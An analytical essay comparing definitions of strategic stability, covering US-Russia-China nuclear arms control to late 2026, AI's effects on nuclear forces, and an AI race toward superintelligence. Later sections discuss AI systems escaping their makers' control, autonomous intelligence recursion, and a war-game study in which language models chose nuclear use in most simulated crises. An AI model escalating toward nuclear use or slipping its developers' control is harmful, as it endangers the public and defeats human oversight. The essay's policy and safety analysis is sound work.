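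The narrow definition does not require rivals to have equal arsenals. Suppose an attacker can destroy 80 percent of a rival's missiles on the ground and then intercept 20 more in flight. A rival with 1,000 missiles has 200 left after the attack, and 180 get through. A rival with 100 has 20 left, and none gets through. The same attacker can therefore have a stable relationship with the first rival and a very unstable one with the second. So China could have good reason to fear missile defenses that Russia could overwhelm.

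Inequality does change which remedies are acceptable. If both sides open their missile bases to inspectors, the stronger side gives up little, but the weaker side may have been relying on keeping its missiles' locations secret. Equal ceilings at the current American level would let China keep building, while ceilings at the Chinese level would require enormous American cuts. China has usually answered that the two largest powers should make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump described a similar response before the Shenzhen meeting, saying that when he asks Chinese officials to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons.

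In 2024 China proposed its preferred measure, an agreement among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Like Warner's first level, the proposal covers all first use. It is hard for Washington to accept because American promises to allies rest partly on the threat of first use. American governments have also long avoided saying in public that they accept being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, so a Chinese official might reasonably distrust an American offer of strategic stability.

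### Did Soviet disagreement undo the theory?

Yost thought that a similar refusal by the Soviets had invalidated the whole concept. Soviet leaders rejected mutual vulnerability, and their planners wanted forces that could limit the damage to their own country. If only one side believed in the theory, Yost argued, it described American hopes rather than the relationship between the two countries.

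Acton first replies that survivable forces protect their owner whether or not the enemy agrees with the theory. Schelling's foreword supports him by listing steps the United States took on its own. It kept some bombers in the air at all times. It retired the Atlas and Titan missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile would take to arrive, and relied instead on Minuteman missiles in scattered, hardened silos and on Polaris submarines, which the Soviet Union would have had to find before it could destroy them.

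That answers about half of Yost's argument. A government can make its own forces safe without anyone's consent, and so remove its own reason to fire early. To remove its rival's reason, it also has to forgo weapons that could destroy the rival's forces, and the rival has to believe it has. Minuteman reassured Americans, but later versions carried several accurate warheads that could threaten Soviet silos. Each government's pursuit of damage limitation gave the other an excuse for its own. The Soviet attitude therefore did make *mutual* stability harder to reach, although it did not make submarines at sea less valuable.

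Acton's second reply is that Moscow signed the treaties anyway. When the Americans urged limits on missile defence at the 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons save lives. Five years later his government accepted strict limits on missile defences in the ABM Treaty. START I, signed in 1991, required the Soviet Union to give up half of its heaviest missiles, the type American first-strike theorists feared most.

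Soviet leaders probably had other motives, as Yost could argue, such as fear of American technology in 1972 and a failing economy in 1991. But this supports Acton's argument, because if governments with different motives can agree on the limits that the theory recommends, they do not have to agree on the theory.

A treaty may be fragile if its parties signed it for different reasons, but an early belief in the theory behind it doesn't guarantee that a country will keep to it. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and its foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. The United States, where the theory began, withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

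### What negotiators have to agree on

An analyst does not need a rival to agree on the definition. An American can ask whether Russian officers fear for their missiles, whatever the officers call that fear. Russian documents are useful evidence even where their vocabulary is loose, because they show what frightens the people who write them. If Russian officials sincerely believe that protests in a neighbouring capital are the first stage of an attack on Russia, that belief could affect how they handle their nuclear forces in a crisis, and an analyst using the narrow definition would then have to take account of it.

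Negotiators do need common definitions, but mostly of specific terms, such as what counts as a deployed warhead and how many warheads to attribute to each bomber. New START had pages of such definitions but did not define strategic stability. As Russia wanted, its preamble recognised that offensive and defensive arms are connected, but the treaty itself left missile defences almost untouched, which the United States wanted. Russia's broad official concept did not stop it from signing this narrow treaty in April 2010, two months after it published the military doctrine with the long list of dangers.

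The definition matters more when governments decide what their talks will cover. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia began a "strategic stability dialogue", and that September they set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second title was broad enough for each side to raise whichever of the other's weapons worried it, so they had an agenda without agreeing on a definition. But when the two delegations met again under the same heading in January 2022, Russia pressed its demand that NATO stop expanding. The Americans refused, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

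The heading was not to blame for that failure, since the two governments would have quarrelled over NATO under any other heading. McDowell argues that the American and Russian understandings of strategic stability have both grown broader and that this limits what dialogue can achieve. The two governments have signed no new treaty on long-range forces since 2010, which is consistent with his view. But in those years Russia also seized Crimea and a major war began in Europe, which would have made a treaty difficult however the negotiators defined their subject.

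### Broad definitions as bargaining positions

One way to test whether a broad definition is a bargaining position is to see whether a government keeps to it when it wants a particular deal. Russia did not in 2010, and it showed flexibility again in 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep New START's main limits in place after the treaty expired in February, to avoid a new arms race. Moscow made this offer without waiting for agreement on the future of NATO or the balance of conventional forces.

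Russia's conditions for a full dialogue on strategic stability are much wider. They include a change in American policy towards Russia, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reports. China has been flexible where it had nothing to give up. In May, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, it endorsed a freeze at the New START levels, which had only ever applied to Washington and Moscow.

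This pattern suggests bargaining but does not prove bad faith. A government may sincerely think that many things affect stability and still accept an agreement about one of them.

Part of the Russian case for linking issues is strong. Suppose a treaty holds two rivals to 1,000 warheads each. One of them then builds conventional missiles that could destroy 300 of the other's warheads on the ground, and interceptors that could stop another 200. The treaty limits are still equal, but the second country can now deliver only 500 warheads in retaliation, and the treaty forbids it to build more to compensate. A negotiator therefore has good reason to refuse to discuss warheads without also discussing interceptors and precision weapons. The two superpowers accepted this in 1990, when they wrote of the relationship between offence and defence.

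The case for adding conventional imbalances to the definition is weaker, though it deserves more sympathy than it usually gets in Washington. A Russian official who expects to lose a conventional war against NATO can argue, as NATO did during the Cold War, that nuclear weapons are needed to offset weaker conventional forces. Acton's definition leaves out the fear of conventional defeat, but governments can still negotiate about it. In 1990 the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a separate treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, while the superpowers were still negotiating START I. Progress in one negotiation made the other easier to accept.

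The broadest linkage is the hardest to defend. Russia and China argue in their 2025 statement that governments should remove the causes of conflict before trying to "manage" confrontation, and that risk reduction will not last while some states encroach on others' core interests. Walton and Gray would agree with much of this. But each government decides for itself what its core interests are, so the principle would let any of them veto risk reduction. It would also delay the most urgent measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, which are most useful to governments that have not settled their quarrels.

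The United States also links issues. It broke off the strategic stability dialogue because of the invasion of Ukraine. That is hard to justify if the dialogue was only about the fear of a first strike, since that fear presumably grew. In 2026 it turned down the Russian offer on New START's limits because, Kommersant reports, it wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

### The talks in late 2026

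At the beginning of December 2026, no two of the three powers were formally negotiating nuclear arms control. When New START expired in February, the American and Russian governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). By August, when the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all.

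Russian officials have since sent mixed signals. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Three weeks later Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming the strategic stability dialogue. He said that contact on arms control consisted of occasional meetings between senior officials at international gatherings, according to Mironov (2026) in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*.

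American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, another case of linkage. During 2026 the two governments talked quietly about the growth of China's arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported that China had offered reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. Officials of all five recognised nuclear powers also met in New York in October, but none of their governments has described the result.

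The Shenzhen declaration promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it sets out no steps or dates. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first. This might be a real concession, or he may have left the demand out because the speech was short. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, interviewed in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), thinks China avoided committing itself to a negotiation it considers unfair.

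The next day, Ryabkov said the summit might become a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov was a little more hopeful on 25 November, expecting the three foreign ministries to keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen. Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) suggests that these subjects may include nuclear risks.

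If the dialogue does begin, some useful work needs no common definition. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and Moscow and Beijing signed an agreement on launch notifications in 2009. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement. They could negotiate one even if they disagreed completely about alliances, Taiwan and the meaning of strategic stability, because they would only have to agree on what counts as a launch.

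## How the choice of definition changes findings about AI and nuclear weapons

Researchers who study AI and nuclear weapons also define strategic stability differently, so they can agree about what a technology does and still disagree about whether it is destabilising. Some ask mainly whether AI could help a country find and destroy another's missiles. Others also worry about accidental launches, or about conventional wars that move too fast for diplomats.

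Most of their claims are predictions. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support its recent operations in Iran.

### Horowitz's two definitions

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* for the Texas National Security Review's spring 2026 roundtable. Horowitz (2026) calls first-strike stability the essence of strategic stability but uses a broader definition. Under that definition, countries are in a stable relationship if they perceive a stable balance of power, including intentions as well as capabilities, and so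 have no need to start or escalate a war "unless it is deliberate". A war is deliberate if a government sees it as its only recourse because another has challenged its core interests.

The difference between Acton's and Horowitz's definitions matters most for accidents. If a software fault caused an uncrewed bomber to drop a nuclear weapon, Horowitz's definition would count it as instability because nobody chose the war, but Acton's would not. Horowitz's definition also covers conventional wars that neither side wants. Like Acton's and Colby's, it excludes cases where a losing state deliberately fires a nuclear weapon to save itself.

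A leader who strikes because he expects to be struck also makes a choice, so "deliberate" is an awkward word here. Horowitz clearly means to count such a strike as instability, since he writes that in a stable crisis two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt.

### Who takes risks with AI

Horowitz's main prediction is that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. A government sure that its submarines would survive can wait while officers check a warning. One that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of an attack has more to gain from a machine that reacts faster, and may accept more errors in return.

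The Soviet Perimeter system is an early example of this reasoning, although it used no machine learning. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

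This prediction requires only the narrow definition. A state that automates its launch system because it fears a first strike has changed its force posture for the reason Acton gives. Instability may therefore lead to dangerous uses of AI as well as result from them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) similarly suggests that fear of falling behind in AI could lead a state to automate more, diversify its nuclear forces or adopt a policy of launching on warning.

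Russia is a harder case because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz links Russia's interest in such weapons to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, describes Poseidon as a way to deliver a nuclear weapon even if the United States attacked Russia's nuclear forces and hunted its submarines. Poseidon is a sign of instability in Acton's sense if Sethi is right about the motive, but not if Horowitz is. Horowitz's explanation would also weaken his own rule, because it would mean that a state with a secure force may take risks with AI for other reasons.

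Horowitz himself suggests one such reason, which is that dictators who distrust their soldiers may prefer machines that cannot refuse an order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions. Both could be right, since a dictator might automate the work of carrying out a launch order and still insist on giving the order himself.

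A government might also automate its nuclear launch system to blackmail an adversary. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because they reduce human control. An article in War on the Rocks considers this motive but concludes that most leaders would not go so far. The blackmailer would not be acting out of fear, but its target would have good reason to fear nuclear first use. Under Acton's definition, the target's reaction would make the relationship unstable.

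### Trusting machines too much and too little

Horowitz thinks the danger from a particular use of AI will change over time. People often overrate a new technology and stop checking its answers, a habit psychologists call automation bias. After failures, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do.

A hypothetical example shows why the first stage worries him most. Suppose a warning program detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 9 percent chance of being real, because false alarms are ten times as common as attacks. A leader who has heard that the program is 99 percent accurate may think the chance is 99 percent. If he would strike at anything above 70 percent, as in the earlier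 example, his misunderstanding could start a war. If engineers reduced false alarms to one day in a million, his estimate would be about right.

Trusting the improved program too little is also dangerous, because officers might ignore it when it correctly tells them that an alarm from an older radar is false. Horowitz adds that slightly too much doubt may help protect against automation bias.

The evidence for overtrust is good, but it comes from outside nuclear forces. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

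There is less evidence that trust passes through these stages in order. Horowitz calls his model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a period of inflated expectations. A nuclear warning system might also have trouble reaching the last stage, because its designers have to train it on simulated attacks, and its operators can learn from false alarms but may never have a real attack to learn from.

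### Sorting the dangers

The table sorts the main effects that researchers expect from AI:

| Proposed effect | Unstable under Acton's definition? | Unstable under Horowitz's? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps an attacker find mobile missiles and submarines | Yes, if their owner fears a first strike | Yes | Mostly conjecture |
| A leader believes a false warning and prepares to fire | Yes | Yes | False alarms and automation bias are real, but none has led to a nuclear launch |
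| A weapon launches by mistake, without anyone's decision | No | Yes | Conjecture for AI systems |
| Conventional war becomes faster | Only if a government fears for its nuclear forces | Yes, if it creates pressure for unwanted escalation | Militaries want the speed, but its nuclear effect is conjecture |
| Deepfakes and false reports inflame a crisis | Only if they make a nuclear attack seem likely | Yes, if they could cause an unwanted war | False reports are common, but their nuclear effect is conjecture |

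Under the narrow definition, the clearest danger is that AI could make nuclear forces easier to track. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost at once. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that as nuclear forces became easier to find, states would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Better tracking would then make false warnings more dangerous, even if the warning systems had not changed.

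Horowitz raises strong practical objections. An attacker would have to track many launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its missiles or aircraft, and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known routes of British or Chinese submarines would take a huge number of sensors.

He concedes that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that a program able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. AI systems were doing such research by 2026, sooner than the earliest of these forecasts. The survey is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress in analysing sensor data, although better software does not remove the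 limits of batteries or of radio under water.

Faster conventional war may make a government fear that it will lose its army before it can decide what to do, or that an attack will kill its leaders and cut off its nuclear forces. Either fear could lead it to give commanders advance authority to fire. Only the second fits Acton's reasoning, and his wording covers it only if the government also expects the enemy to use nuclear weapons. Ford would ask whether AI made a quick victory look possible with few enough losses to be worth attempting. His definition could count that as instability even if nobody's nuclear forces were in danger.

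Sethi's example of disinformation is an AI-generated video of a national leader making a nuclear threat. If the other side believed the video, it would cause instability in the narrow sense. A fake video of a massacre might push two countries towards war without making either expect a nuclear attack, so it would count as a cause of instability only under a broader definition.

### Findings under another definition

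Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a paper for SIPRI (2025), conclude that military AI could undermine strategic stability even if it is not used in nuclear systems. They define stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, including to stop a conventional offensive or avoid defeat. Their main argument also holds under Acton's narrow definition, because they expect autonomous conventional weapons to make some retaliatory forces more vulnerable. But they expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, so under this definition the danger is greatest for smaller nuclear powers such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

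Acton's definition also covers some arms build-ups that Chernavskikh and Palayer's excludes. They think China is probably building more nuclear weapons partly because it fears advanced American conventional forces, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous. A build-up is not an incentive to strike, so their definition does not count it as instability. Acton's would count it if China feared that those forces would support a nuclear first strike. This is one of the few cases where evidence about real forces bears on the question, though China's motives are uncertain and AI is only part of the threat it sees.

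Sethi reaches a more reassuring conclusion. She thinks AI leaves the foundation of "deterrence stability", each side's ability to retaliate, intact because no attacker could be certain of destroying every weapon. That uncertainty gives a cautious leader good reason not to attempt a disarming strike, but it is less comforting to a government that might lose most of its missiles. Suppose the government has 50 and expects between zero and five to survive. The chance that five would survive may deter its enemy, but the government may still put its forces on alert or fire a few weapons early for fear that none would. Her conclusion therefore holds better for first-strike stability than for Acton's definition, which includes those reactions. Sethi herself warns that perceived gaps in AI could push states towards pre-emption.

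Zatsepina, who uses Warner's first level, argues that AI makes misunderstandings between Russia and the West more dangerous. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" and suggests taking active steps before an enemy moves. Software built around Western assumptions might misclassify such steps as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina presents this argument as conceptual and makes no claim about which AI systems Russia has put into its nuclear forces. The argument also works under Acton's definition. Her argument about an AI arms race is harder to fit under either definition, because both exclude competition over AI until it changes nuclear forces.

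The roundtable's editors, Trinkunas and Lin, define stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no "rational incentive" to escalate to nuclear use. The word "rational" is a problem because one of the roundtable's main worries, the subject of Rose McDermott's essay, is that leaders under pressure will not be rational. A leader who fires in panic may have no rational incentive to do so, and only the part of the definition about mutual deterrence could cover that case. Acton's phrase "has or perceives" covers mistaken fears more easily.

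The contributors are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term, but the editors find some encouragement in the war in Ukraine, where drones, cyber operations and precise long-range weapons have had large effects without contributing to nuclear escalation so far. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that such weapons may give states alternatives to nuclear use. That would be good for stability under their definition, but under Ford's the same weapons could be destabilising if they made a war between great powers look winnable without nuclear weapons.

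They suggest that the United States could give up its fixed land-based missiles, rely on submarines and aircraft, and wait until an attack had landed before retaliating. A false warning would then put much less pressure on a president. But the country would depend more on submarines, which AI might one day help an enemy find. Ford warned of a similar problem with a treaty that left only submarine missiles.

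### What war games can show

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, leading AI models made the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. They used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulated conflicts, according to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. The figure is weak evidence of what governments would do, since none is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, but it raises doubts about asking such models for advice in a crisis.

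Under Warner's first level, every first use in the games would count as a sign of instability, but a researcher applying Acton's definition would need to know why each model fired. The models' written reasoning might help, though it may not reveal what produced the choice. A better test would be to run the same crisis twice, once with the missiles exposed to attack and once with them safe at sea. If the models fired as often in both versions, the risk of losing the missiles would probably not be the main reason.

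## Defining stability in a competition to build advanced AI

Even without affecting missiles, AI could also set states against each other if each feared that the other would build a far more powerful system first. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The leading American AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Their Chinese competitors are not far behind. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI, might follow soon afterwards.

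In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race to build advanced AI. A rival may overtake the country that started the race, the competition may lead to war, and the people building the system may lose control of it. Earlier arms races carried the risks of defeat and war, but not the risk of losing control to something more intelligent than its makers. Gavin observes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that analysts increasingly judge AI by whether it adds to stability. But an AI race has no exact equivalent of a nuclear first strike, so it is less clear what they should be judging.

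### The definitions transposed

Each nuclear definition has a rough equivalent for a competition to build advanced AI. The wording below is adapted because the originals concerned nuclear-armed states or great powers.

| Whose definition | What "stable" would mean |
|---|---|
| Acton | No state has, or perceives, a reason to rush, cut safety work or attack a rival's AI programme from fear that the rival will first gain a disabling advantage. |
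| Warner, first level | No state has any incentive to expand its AI programme or to be the first to use advanced AI to disable a rival. |
| Colby | No state has an incentive to attack a rival's AI programme, or to disable the rival with its own, except to defend vital interests in extreme circumstances. |
| Ford | No great power has a significant incentive to use armed force against another, whether to stop its AI programme or to exploit a lead. |
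| Warner, second level | States with advanced AI programmes are not fighting each other. |
| Walton and Gray | The international system is unlikely to produce a great-power war, with AI as one influence among many. |
| Warner, third level | States with advanced AI programmes enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. |

A disabling advantage is a lead that would leave the other side unable to defend itself. Most writers on AI call it a decisive strategic advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the American think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically give a country this advantage. The size of the gap matters more, and China would probably remain a great power if its systems always stayed nearly as good as America's.

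The AI version of Acton's definition excludes far more of the competition than the nuclear version does, because companies build most AI systems to make money. A country whose laboratories are rushing to build AGI for profit is not unstable under this definition, but the rush may well frighten other countries into behaviour that does count as instability.

### Fear and ambition

Whether fear drives a race depends partly on how dangerous winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging state, each of which can race with standard safety measures or pause to make its system as safe as possible. The results depend on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause and technological uncertainty. In the model, that harm can exceed the benefits of winning, in which case self-interest may favour a pause.

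A simpler version with invented numbers shows why this matters for the definition. Suppose two equally advanced states each score 0 if both pause. If either races, there is some chance that the system escapes control, which costs both states 100. Otherwise the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 80. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and for simplicity the chance of losing control stays the same. One state's expected results are then:

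| | 20% chance of losing control | 60% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 60 | −20 |
| Both race | −12 | −56 |
| Its rival races alone | −84 | −92 |

When the chance of losing control is 60 percent, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. It should race only if it thinks the rival is more than about 36 percent likely to race. This closely resembles Schelling's problem of the householder and the burglar. Acton's definition suits it well because the only reason to race is fear that the rival will.

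At 20 percent, a state does better by racing regardless of what its rival does. Reassurance would not stop it, so negotiators would have to make racing alone less rewarding. Warner's first level includes racing driven by ambition, whereas Acton's definition covers only racing driven by fear.

In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. A game theorist could call this outcome stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. Ford's comparison of strategic stability to a Nash equilibrium therefore works only if the equilibrium is peaceful.

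"Unstable" can also describe an agreement that would not last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race because a country could break out of it too easily. That is a reason to doubt that a treaty would last, but it doesn't show that competing without one would be safer.

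### Fear of what a rival may become

A leader in a nuclear crisis may fear that missiles will arrive within minutes, whereas a government in an AI race is more likely to fear that its rival will be able to do whatever it likes in a year or two, so an attack on the rival's data centres would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Acton's nuclear definition already covers some preventive attacks, but they become the main case in the AI version.

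The calculation changes too, because the government has to guess what its rival would do with a lead. Suppose an attack on the rival's AI programme would lead to fighting that does 30 units of harm, and domination by the rival would do 100. The government thinks the rival has a 50 percent chance of gaining a disabling advantage and, if it does, an 80 percent chance of using it to dominate. The expected harm from waiting is 40, so the government should attack. If it put the second chance at only 40 percent, the expected harm from waiting would fall to 20 and it should wait.

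*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might lower that estimate by showing that it would not trample other countries even if it could. Adversaries would need only enough confidence in this restraint to decide against preventive war. But the United States would have to reassure them before it gained the advantage, and a government can change its mind once nobody is able to stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia, for one, would take little comfort from American promises.

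### No agreed second strike

Nuclear rivals can reassure themselves by hiding submarines. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show what this achieves. Suppose a first strike has probability *π* of disarming the enemy and winning a prize. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*, and the strike itself costs *I* either way. It is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

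*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] ÷ *π*

If *I* is 5 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 17. With a 10 percent chance, the prize would have to exceed 950. Forces that can survive an attack keep *π* low, so a first strike is almost never worthwhile.

The paper's model of an AGI race has no such protection. The winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers the same ruin. A January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe because they regard defeat as worse. In the table above, states race at a 60 percent risk only if each expects the other to race.

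The assumption of total domination is also doubtful. A country that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear submarines, at least until its rival used AI to find them or stop their missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts even by a superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect spies to erase any lead. Another Lowy Institute essay from the same month likewise argues that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb and that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow American ones.

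If Fearon is right, a secure nuclear arsenal would also serve as a second-strike capability in the AI race, because no rival's lead in AI would completely disable a country that had one. The race would then be most dangerous for countries without such an arsenal, or if AI had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy. Even a country with a secure arsenal might still fear economic subjection. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) therefore tries to distinguish an early lead that fades from one that keeps reinforcing itself. A secure arsenal would not help governments tell the two apart, which they would have to do before the evidence was available.

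### What rivals can see

During the Cold War, analysts could count silos and bombers, but tests of what an AI system can do are often imprecise, and two governments may reach different conclusions from the same results. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies can watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

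Arnold worries that American officials could either overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or they might learn of a new design too late. He also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, and so wants to attack first. Schelling found that this kind of suspicion adds no risk between calculating players unless the basic risk is already high. In an AI race it may be, since each side would have good reason to fear the other's success as well as its attack.

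Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. A company that cuts safety tests to beat a domestic competitor is not acting out of fear of a foreign power, so the AI version of Acton's definition does not cover its motive. But officials in Beijing would see only that American systems were improving faster. If their alarm led China to rush as well, the commercial race would have caused instability even in the narrow sense.

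Some companies do share their governments' fear of rival states. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could soon enable repression on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power. The argument is defensive, but a Chinese official might fear the lead it calls for.

### A danger with no adversary

A country with no rivals could still lose control of a superintelligent system. Under Acton's definition, its situation would be stable until it lost control. The AI version of the definition covers this danger only indirectly, when fear of a rival makes a state cut its safety work.

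The wording also misses attacks motivated by fear of an accident rather than fear of a disabling advantage. A government might destroy another country's data centre because it expected the system inside to escape control and harm everyone. The definition could include this motive, but the two fears can call for conflicting policies. A government that worries about its rival's lead has reason to keep its research secret, while one that worries about its rival's carelessness may want to share its best safety methods.

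### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) address both fears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the most discussed proposal for deterrence in an AI race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, because the rival could use a superintelligence to overpower them, or lose control of it, in which case they might not survive. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

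"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja later explained that mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on disabling a threatening project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it "preemption", though the usual term would be "prevention", because the rival is not about to attack.

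States would have to maintain the arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to agree on an escalation ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss which activities would provoke it, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others become alarmed. The original strategy also includes building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next.

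For Hendrycks and Khoja, stability seems to mean that rival projects stay visible and vulnerable, so that nobody can bid for dominance unopposed and a war isn't needed to prevent it. The outcome they want is close to Ford's, but their method is closer to Colby's, because they count the threat of sabotage as part of stability. Under Acton's definition, carrying out that sabotage would count as instability, and so would preparing for it out of the same fear of a rival's dominance. Those preparations might still leave both sides safer if they persuaded everyone not to race, just as submarines ordered out of fear might.

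The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also relied on vulnerability, because it left American and Soviet cities exposed. Each side can threaten the other's data centres as it can cities, but destroying a data centre also disarms its owner, as destroying a missile silo does. Schelling wanted cities exposed and missiles protected, and his theory doesn't specify whether a target that resembles both should be exposed or protected.

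### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, argued that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, since no obvious threshold separates a tolerable project from a threatening one. And a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably prevent it.

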